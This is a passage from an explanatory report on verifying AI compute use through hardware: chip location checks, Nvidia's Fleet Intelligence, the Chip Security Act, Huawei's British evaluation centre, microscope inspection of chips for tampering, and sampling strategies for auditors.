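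Repairs may be a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same overall rate per GPU, the company's 10,000 H100s would have about 485 interruptions in a quarter. Many might need only a restart, but anyone who opened an enclosure would have a chance to tamper with it.

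One solution is to put spare accelerators in each enclosure, so it can keep working after a few fail. This suits Nvidia's 72-GPU racks better than Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips. But a larger enclosure has more surface to protect, and an owner who breaks into it gains access to more accelerators.

Petrie and Aarne do not give a price for the finished system. Their rough guess is that an extra 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. At $30,000 per H100, the company's chips cost $300 million, so these limits come to $3–6 million, $15 million, and $60 million.

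### A single point of failure and a possible off-switch

If every accelerator relied on the same guarantee processor, one flaw could affect them all. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could assign thousands of experts to look for such a flaw and then exploit it across all its chips. They suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote when they disagree, but one compromised processor might then be enough to disrupt the accelerator. Petrie's blocks could use several different designs, so that breaking one type would not unlock the chip.

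Owners might also fear that a foreign government could use the device to spy on them or shut down their computers. Petrie and colleagues respond that the device would never send information out without the owner's permission and review, and could work in a data centre with no internet connection. Owners could compile updates from published code themselves, and no government could approve an update on its own.

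In the 2024 proposal, devices might have to install an update every three months to keep working. To limit the power this would give the signatories, Petrie and colleagues would let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips. But Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could fix a flaw in that basic version without the owners' cooperation.

Petrie's blocks pose a similar risk, since destroying every licensing key would permanently disable the chips. He proposes distributed backups, and keys that work only when several parties cooperate. Licences would also last long enough, perhaps several days, for a broken connection to be restored.

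The simplest approach to verifying compute-use declarations is to leave out the off-switch. A verifier needs a signed record and a seal that shows tampering, and neither requires the power to stop the accelerator. An interlock could still block traffic because all traffic passes through it, so the owner would want its own experts to audit the code and hardware.

Owners may accept some of these risks if they get something in return. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that verification technology could make it feasible to export AI chips more widely while keeping detailed guarantees about their use.

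### Prototypes and funding

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf components. They expected each unit to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and planned to make all the hardware and software open source. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. These measurements could help a verifier check whether a declared workload is plausible, but measuring power from outside does not test an interlock or a secure enclosure.

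Software versions are closer to practical use. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor can compare these signatures with detailed logs. But this approach relies on keys inside ordinary processors, and the October 2025 findings showed that someone with physical access could extract such keys.

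For the full system, Petrie and Aarne propose an outside research programme costing $10–100 million. It would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, an open guarantee processor, a reliable record of each computation and software to check that record against the rules. Their estimates for these four projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system.

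They want independent teams to try to defeat the enclosure and the checking software before anyone relies on them. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing, and expect that it will remain possible to circumvent both on-chip and external verification until research makes substantial progress. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the new hardware is easy to fit to existing accelerators. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until accelerator makers build the functions into new chips.

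## Chip location checks, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Hardware that certifies what a chip has computed is still years away, but companies already use attestation to check a simpler declaration, the chip's location. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, so a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore may have to promise to keep its chips there. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are, covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

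Some buyers break that promise. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China this way in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 33,000 H100s, enough to perform the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in nine days. In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

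### Timing a signed reply

The main technical proposal is delay-based location verification. It uses the GPU's existing ability to sign a verifier's random number, and works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
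4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes a time t, and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than ct/2. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light moves through glass fibre at about two thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travels only through fibre. A cautious verifier would still use the higher limit, because the owner might send the signal part of the way by radio. Cables rarely run straight, so the chip is probably much closer than either limit.

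| Round-trip time | Furthest possible distance | Furthest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |
| 133 milliseconds | 20,000 km (anywhere on Earth) | 13,300 km |

Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so if a chip replies to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so ruling out the mainland from a landmark there would require a reply in under a millisecond.

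Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 40 milliseconds to produce a signature, its reply would take that long even from the next room, and the verifier could conclude only that the chip is within 6,000 km. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but only if it knows that no chip of that model can sign faster. Each millisecond that an owner could secretly cut from the signing time would allow the chip to be 150 km farther away than the verifier calculates. An auditor would therefore want to measure the fastest possible signature on real chips.

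An owner can delay a reply but can't send a valid one before the random number arrives, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection. A fast reply shows that a chip is near a landmark. The test can't show that a chip is far from one, because network congestion or a deliberate delay can slow a reply just as distance does. To show that a chip is not in China, its owner therefore has to show that it is near a landmark somewhere else.

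The method would be fairly cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. IAPS researchers also estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Transformer notes that a successful demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so existing servers might be enough. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through data centre walls.

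A verifier can measure timing itself, which is not true of most of the evidence discussed so far. A state that distrusted Nvidia's servers could set up its own landmark and would need Nvidia only for the certificates that identify the chips. An owner could not pass the check by relaying the landmark's challenge to a distant chip, because the relay adds time. But the state would still have to trust that each attestation key had stayed inside its chip, because an owner who extracted a key could put it in a small computer beside the landmark and use the chip anywhere in the world.

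### Chips that do not answer

A delay test cannot locate a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or in a data centre with no internet connection. It also cannot locate a smuggled chip whose new owner blocks the challenge. In all these cases the landmark gets no reply, just as it would if the chip were broken.

The test can still reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to visit. If a cloud provider in Malaysia has declared 1,000 chips and 960 of them respond from close by, an inspector can ask to see the other 40. The inspector needs a register of the chips sold, since no one would notice if an unregistered chip went missing, and a rule on how long a chip may go without responding before the owner has to explain. The tests also have to be frequent, because a chip tested only on the last day of each quarter could spend the rest of the quarter elsewhere.

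Location checks help verify N, the number of chips in a compute-use declaration. If 10,000 chips all respond from the declared site, the verifier knows that the company hasn't moved them to a building in another country.

A chip can also stay in its permitted country while someone in a prohibited one uses it remotely. Some Chinese firms rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying chips, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules against this practice, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A location test at such a data centre would correctly show where the chips were, but not who the customer was.

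### Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to requirement

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPU health. Customers would install it themselves, and it could read data from the GPUs but not change their settings. In the announcement, Nvidia said the software would warn about overheating and failing parts, and did not mention smuggling.

Press reports that month said the software could also estimate a chip's location. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said it could do this from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, and would support the Blackwell generation first. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, put the accuracy at about the level of IP geolocation, which guesses a computer's location from its internet address and is usually better at identifying the country than the city. Tom's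 Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers, who have no reason to install it.

In May 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available at no charge. A program on each server, called an agent, sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or on request, it also sends signed measurements from the GPUs to Nvidia's attestation service for checking.

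At launch, this attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service could monitor the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example but not check their signatures. H100s can sign reports, however, and researchers had already used H100s to demonstrate delay-based verification.

It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. Nvidia's post from May describes the attestation in some detail but doesn't mention timing the replies. The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, list a location field for each machine and for each "compute zone", a group of machines at one site, without explaining where the values come from. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the operator can type in the name of a compute zone when registering a machine and change it later, so a label like this is just another declaration. A location taken from an internet address would be better evidence, but the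 operator might disguise the address by sending its traffic through another country. Only a timed, signed reply would give the distance limit described above.

On 30 November 2026, as Congress prepared to question Nvidia about how its advanced chips had reached China, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

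The results are meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Accounts differ on who would present them. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes Nvidia verifying the chips during the bureau's inspections, while TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes customers using the tool to prove which chips they have and where. The difference matters to providers because it bears on what Nvidia can share without asking them.

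TecnoAndroid reported that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for providers that refuse. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying those providers, but that would not recover the chips they already had.

The 100,000 GPUs are ten times the size of the example cluster, but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia has not said how many of them are recent enough for attestation. As TecnoAndroid observes, the number indicates how widely customers use the tool, not how well it catches diverted chips.

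### Who runs the service and who sees the data

Nvidia (2026) publishes the Fleet Intelligence agent, which runs on the customer's servers, under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can inspect, change and reuse its code. But Nvidia controls the parts that decide whether a GPU passes.

| Part | Who runs it | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on each server | The operator | Source code |
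| Cloud service and dashboard | Nvidia | Documentation |
| Attestation service | Nvidia | Documentation and signed reference values |

A customer worried about spying can check what information the open agent would send out, either by reading its code or by having it write a sample of its data to a local file. A verifier worries instead that the customer might change the data before sending it. Publishing the agent's code does not help the verifier, because the customer runs the agent and controls the operating system beneath it.

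This limits the use of Fleet Intelligence for checking compute-use declarations. The agent reports how busy each GPU is and how much power it draws, which could help a verifier estimate U, the share of peak speed the chips reached. However, Nvidia's *Architecture* shows that these readings pass through the driver and other software on the host before the agent exports them. Nvidia says that the GPU signs its attestation evidence, but does not say that it signs the utilisation figures. A company that wanted to report four days of training as serving or idle time could try to alter the readings before they are exported.

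The operator can also stop the agent or remove a machine from the service with a single command, but that would leave a trace in Nvidia's records. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* says the inventory lists when each machine joined and, if the operator removed it, when it left. In the Malaysian example, the regulator could see that 40 machines left on day 60 and ask where they went.

The operator can see the data on a dashboard, and a cloud provider and its tenant can each have access to information about the same machines. Nvidia hosts all of this data and also collects anonymous information about faults across its customers' fleets. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days. An importing government might reasonably object to a foreign company holding a year's record of where the country's AI chips were and how heavily they were used.

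An operator can share a signed copy of its inventory. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that anyone with the service's public key can check the file with a free, open-source tool, which prints "Verified OK" if the check succeeds. That result means Nvidia's service produced the file and nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the contents are true, or whether a location came from a timed reply or an operator's label.

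Nvidia does not record these signatures in a public transparency log, and says the check is sound without one. That is correct for detecting changes to a file, but a log would make it harder for Nvidia to give two auditors different versions of the same inventory without anyone noticing. A rival state would probably worry about this, though an American auditor might not.

### The Chip Security Act

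Nvidia made its requirement a condition for certain customers. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement for chipmakers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to track where the chips are and to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them. It does not specify a tracking method. Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: inspections, sworn statements by companies, and a signal from the chip when it connects.

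These options would produce different kinds of evidence. A sworn statement is a declaration backed by a legal penalty, with no supporting evidence from the chip. An inspection shows what was in the building that day. A signal from the chip can be repeated daily, and MIT Technology Review considers it the hardest option to evade. But if the chip only reported its position, the report would be only as reliable as the source of that position. Timing the chip's reply from outside avoids relying on that source.

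The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the options in September 2026 and concluded that the signal was also the cheapest. This fits the low estimates from IAPS. The signal is cheap because a landmark can test thousands of chips without anyone travelling to see them. Inspectors would still have to look for the chips that don't respond.

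The industry's objections concern feasibility more than cost per chip. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress passed any law. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. The association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote that month that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable.

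The bill's supporters reply that the hardware already exists. As introduced, the bill gave chipmakers 180 days after enactment to comply, but a major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years. James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switches, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

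Nvidia's November announcement weakens the argument that location checks are unworkable in principle. But locating chips through a service that customers run on cooperating servers is much easier than finding chips whose owners want to hide them, and Nvidia has not published test results for either.

By early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Several members of Congress wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate was considering it alongside two other proposals on chip security. Nvidia's requirement could help the bill by showing that tracking is practical, or weaken the case for it by addressing some of the lawmakers' concerns without a law. Nvidia can change or drop its requirement at any time, but it could not do that with a statute.

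The bill would let the government locate a chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. That law would resemble licensing schemes in which an unlicensed chip loses most of its functions. It would also address silent chips that a location test can't find.

### China's questions to Nvidia

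Importing countries have reason to see location checks differently from the exporter. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that he welcomed safeguards against smugglers, but that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. He worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

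China objects on security grounds. In 2025, its top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether features such as location tracking could act as backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia said its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. It repeated the denial when it introduced Fleet Intelligence, adding that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology.

That last claim can be true even though the chips are traceable. Delay-based verification needs a key that signs messages, a network connection and a clock controlled by someone else. A laboratory that opened the chip would find the key, which customers also need for confidential computing, but no dedicated tracking component. Any chip that can prove its identity over a network can reveal roughly where it is, unless its owner blocks the challenge.

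China could therefore partly check for tracking without Nvidia's help. Its experts could read the agent's source code and compile it themselves, or run the GPUs without it. They could also put the GPUs behind a firewall and record every attempted transmission. If GPUs without the agent never sent anything unexpected, that would be fair evidence against routine tracking, but weaker evidence against a hidden function that waits for a particular signal.

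A kill switch is harder to rule out, because no number of tests that fail to trigger one could prove that it doesn't exist. To rule one out, an inspector would need the same closed firmware and design files as an auditor of Nvidia's attestation. Nvidia's denial is some evidence, because the company would lose customers around the world if somebody proved it false, but the regulator can't check it.

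Even a complete inspection would cover only the firmware that existed that day. Nvidia holds the signing keys, so it could later approve a version with new functions, willingly or under a legal order. An importing state could refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes. It would be better if the state's chips required its signature as well as Nvidia's before accepting new firmware, much as Caliptra can require the owner's.

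China and the United States would probably disagree about who should inspect. China might not accept a laboratory that Nvidia chose and paid. The United States might not let Nvidia give its source code to a Chinese state laboratory, even though some foreign vendors have opened their code to government evaluators. An inspector who found a flaw could use it to extract attestation keys, which would let the owner of a smuggled chip fake its location. A laboratory in a third country might reduce the problem if both governments trusted it to keep any flaws private until Nvidia had fixed them.

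Nvidia can currently deny having a kill switch because its location checks do not stop a chip from working. If American law made the chips depend on a licence, as Foster proposes, the importing state would know without an inspection that somebody abroad could restrict them.

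## Outside inspection of a vendor's code and silicon

An auditor who distrusts the vendor needs evidence that doesn't rest on the vendor's word. Baker and colleagues divide the job of getting it into four steps: disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, test it for vulnerabilities, and deal with whatever the tests find. These are their main options for the two lowest layers of the system:

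| Step | Firmware | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish the source code, or show it to the auditor in confidence | Publish or show the design files, or use a designer and factory that the verifier trusts |
| Confirm | Measure the code at start-up; read the memory that holds the first stage | Take apart and image a random sample of chips, or watch them being made |
| Test | Mathematical proofs, simulated attacks and ordinary tests | The same |
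| Mitigate | Install an update or revoke keys | Stop using the chips, revoke keys or rely on other evidence |

Measurement can usually confirm which firmware a chip is running, except for the first code that runs at startup, because a malicious version of that code could report the hash of a legitimate one. Baker and colleagues think the auditor may therefore have to open some chips and read the memory that holds this code, though perhaps not the code for later stages.

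To confirm the hardware, the auditor checks that the finished chip matches the layout, the drawing the factory works from, and that the layout matches the circuit that experts have reviewed. Chip companies already do similar work when they investigate failures or suspect a competitor of copying. The auditor could also rerun the software that turns a circuit into a layout, but it may not give the same result twice, and running it on a single design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

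Research on hardware tampering often assumes that the designer is honest and the factory is not. A state that distrusts Nvidia would have to suspect the designer too, and checking that a chip matches its design would not reveal dishonesty in the design itself. Even the peak speed, H, would be uncertain. If the designer had rated the H100 at half its true speed, the 20 days of training that the company declared as 8.5 × 10^24 operations would actually have used 1.7 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones or, for more precision, working out the operations per clock cycle from a scan of the chip and measuring the clock speed separately.

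### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has tried this kind of inspection on a foreign vendor's software. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the source code of equipment that operators used in national networks.

Huawei owned the centre, but the government supervised it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. The NCSC's chief executive also chaired the board that reported on the centre each year, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

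According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. One failed to get clearance and had to leave. British security teams approved the building for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Both sides therefore accepted terms that gave a state's experts access to a vendor's secrets.

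| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| Products evaluated | 39 | 42 | 24 |
| Operators' deployments evaluated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Software builds matched to source code | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The number of products fell in 2020 because the core work had to take place inside the secure building, and the pandemic limited how many people could be there.

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, the code redefined safe functions as unsafe ones, and the HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers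 were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The NCSC attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe that they came from interference by the Chinese state. This finding does not rule out a backdoor, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake and would be easy to miss among several hundred real mistakes.

### Matching source code to shipped software

The centre had read only the source code that Huawei supplied. To learn about the equipment in the networks, it had to show that this code produced the software installed there. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it.

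Even with the full code, the centre could not reproduce Huawei's builds exactly, because some of Huawei's build machines still held leftovers from earlier builds and some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. The centre therefore settled for showing that two versions were equivalent, with every difference explained. By the end of 2018 it had done this for one product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

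The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported eight successful matches, eight years after the first attempt. The Board still called the matching a "bespoke project" because Huawei's ordinary build process did not produce the matches, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Huawei then committed to matching every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

The centre also had to repeat work because Huawei supplied different versions to different customers. In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries.

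An auditor of AI chips would have some advantages. The company's 10,000 H100s could all run the same few pieces of firmware, and the firmware that matters for attestation is much smaller than a mobile network's software. But outsiders apparently can't rebuild AMD's published firmware either, and the Huawei case suggests that a vendor that didn't plan for reproducible builds from the start may need years to achieve them.

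### How far the vendor's cooperation went

Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and they found no major problem. However, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020. It also mentions a contractual matter that, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board insisted that this choice must belong to the NCSC alone. An auditor of AI chips would need the same right, because a vendor that picks the samples can withhold the bad ones.

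A third country can also disrupt an inspection. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies named on it. It soon added Huawei UK, which owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, and the centre then had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020, Huawei and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agreed to move the evaluation centre into a separate company, which they saw as the only way to keep it running.

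The sanctions also led Huawei to begin replacing American components in its products, and the HCSEC Oversight Board expected the centre to need more skill and effort in hardware analysis to offer the same confidence. In July 2020, the British government advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, partly because the NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The centre had spent most of its first decade on software, and checking chips requires different equipment.

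### Comparing a chip with its design files

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether an inspector could spot small changes to a chip. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One of the researchers had designed the chips, so the team had both the design files and the finished silicon. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the research.

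Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment, which the team presented in 2023. They could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. They prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, then took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers. These layers contain the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. An algorithm aligned the images with the design and compared them cell by cell, without information about where the changes were.

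The algorithm found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change on the three older chips but missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, about one in 3,000. A person can recheck 500 cells, so the team was cautiously optimistic.

The changes may have been missed because the images were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because some cells with different functions look the same. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. For each type of cell, they averaged the positions of its vias (tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots) over many copies, which removed most of the noise. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions.

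Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip had identical patterns, as did one pair each on the 40- and 90-nanometre chips. In many of the most similar pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. An attacker who swapped such cells could reverse an output without the change showing in images of this kind.

The new comparison method detected all 40 of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But the earlier team had chosen its changes more or less at random. Dorschel and colleagues considered what a knowledgeable attacker would change in Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan also uses. In their 28-nanometre version, swapping two cells was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They worked with design files and simulations and did not manufacture the altered chip. Ordinary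 use might also reveal such a crude change, though a subtler one could stay inactive until triggered.

An honest designer can defend against this by keeping look-alike library cells out of security-critical circuits, with little effect on the chip's area or speed. These cells can be identified in advance, and avoiding them makes the chip easier for an auditor to inspect. This has to happen before manufacture, so it doesn't help with the H100s already in use.

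### Leading-edge chips

The H100 is made with a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres, smaller than anything the experiments covered. The trend across the four older chips suggests that inspection gets harder at smaller sizes.

Size also makes a whole chip hard to inspect. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which is up to 20 billion gates at four transistors per gate, although much of the chip is memory. At one false alarm per 3,000 gates, inspectors would have up to 6.7 million places to check by hand. A security block such as Caliptra is a more realistic target. It has about 1.64 million gates, roughly the size of the whole 2023 experiment, so the same rate would give around 550 false alarms.

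Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only certain components, such as the security module, to save time. The auditor would still have to trace the wires that connect the module to the rest of the chip. They warn that a published root of trust could be a decoy that is present in the silicon but controls nothing.

Preparing a chip for the electron microscope destroys it, so the auditor has to infer the condition of the chips still running from the ones destroyed. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, the versions with enough detail need a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator.

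A cheaper method uses infrared light, which passes through silicon. A lightly modified digital camera can use it to photograph the lowest layers of metal through the back of a chip. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) proposes this for chips already mounted in finished products, in packages that leave the back of the silicon accessible. On a server, someone would first have to remove the cooling equipment.

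Silicon only lets through wavelengths longer than about 1,000 nanometres, so the camera cannot resolve the details of a single modern cell, though it can show whether a large block of circuits is missing, added or in the wrong place. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* proposes using self-tests, in which the chip checks its own circuits, to detect smaller changes. An inspector might use the camera on every chip in a sample and send only a few to the microscope.

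### How many chips to sample

Suppose somebody has altered a share f of the chips, and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being a normal chip, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one altered chip. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

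| Share of chips altered | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 32% | 8 |

The last row applies if the company has to tamper with every chip used in a hidden run. A run of 10^25 operations within a quarter needs about 3,200 of its 10,000 H100s, so the auditor would have to destroy only eight chips to have a good chance of catching it. If altering a handful of chips were enough to hide the whole run, a row nearer the top of the table would apply. At $30,000 per chip, destroying 299 chips would cost about $9 million, or 3% of the cluster, and destroying 2,995 would cost about $90 million.

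These figures hold only if the imaging always recognises an altered chip. If it does so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. If f is 1% and d is 50%, 300 samples give a 78% chance of catching an altered chip, and the auditor needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

Even that may be too generous, because the formula assumes that each failure is independent. Someone who swaps two cells that look identical will probably make the same swap in every altered chip. An auditor who can't see the swap in one chip won't find it by inspecting 300 or more.

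A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so removing and scanning them one at a time is also slow. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of the chip, stripping each down to a different layer and scanning them all at once. This works well if the factory altered every chip in the same way. If only 1% are altered, most scans of the affected layer will come from normal chips, so this method is much less useful for catching rare alterations than fully scanning randomly chosen chips.

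The source of the sampled chips also affects what an auditor can find. Chips bought from a distributor could reveal a backdoor that the vendor put in every chip, but not changes the declaring party made after delivery. To detect those, an inspector has to choose chips from the declaring party's racks without warning and keep custody of them on the way to the laboratory.

### Measuring devices that rivals build together

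Arms-control experts have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before the owner dismantles the warhead. A radiation detector could do this, but its readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement internally and displays only yes or no.

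The host fears that the inspector has built such a device to record secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has built it to give a positive result every time. So the two sides design it together and agree on every component. Britain and Norway developed a prototype this way in a project that began in 2007.

After the measurement, the host won't let the device leave because it may contain secret readings, so the inspector can never take it apart. One solution is to build several identical copies. The inspector chooses at random which copy to use and takes others home to dismantle.

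Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles five. If the host has rigged a single copy, the chance that the inspector happens to use it is 10%. Rigging more copies makes it likelier that the inspector uses a rigged one, but also that another turns up on the workbench. With five rigged copies, the host succeeds only if the inspector uses one of them and dismantles exactly the five honest ones:

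5/10 × 1/126 = 0.4%

The host has at most a 10% chance of success, and the inspector can lower that by asking for more copies. This calculation, like the one for chips, assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged device.

An H100 is a poor fit for this approach because Nvidia designed it without involving either party and it is far more complicated than a single-purpose device. The smaller guarantee processor and network tap are better candidates. Two states could agree on the design, order more than they need, and let each side pick some to destroy before the rest go into service. For existing accelerators, a verifier could at least choose its samples while the chips are still in their crates and seal the others until installation.

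The evidence from arms control is limited, though. Information barriers have worked as prototypes and in exercises, but no treaty in force relies on one to confirm that an object is a warhead. The states involved have also spent decades developing inspection rules, which AI verification would have to create from the beginning.

### Who could do the auditing

At least five kinds of organisation could examine the hardware behind a compute-use declaration. They differ in what they can access, what they would have to keep secret, and whose interests they serve.

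| Candidate | Access | Secrecy | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired laboratory | Whatever the vendor hands over | The vendor usually keeps the full report | Paid by the vendor |
| Large customer | Source code, by agreement | Publishes after the vendor has fixed the flaws | May itself be a declaring party |
| Academics | Published code and chips they can buy | Free to publish | Independent of the vendor, but subject to their own country's laws |
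| National laboratory | Good equipment; closed code only if the vendor or its government agrees | May classify what it finds | Its own government |
| Treaty body | Whatever the treaty grants | Has to keep vendors' secrets from its own members | Shared among the members |

Reviews by hired laboratories are the easiest to arrange. A rival state could ask to choose the laboratory from the S.A.F.E. programme's list, or to pay for the review. Large customers have more leverage over the vendor, as Google had when it reviewed Intel's TDX code.

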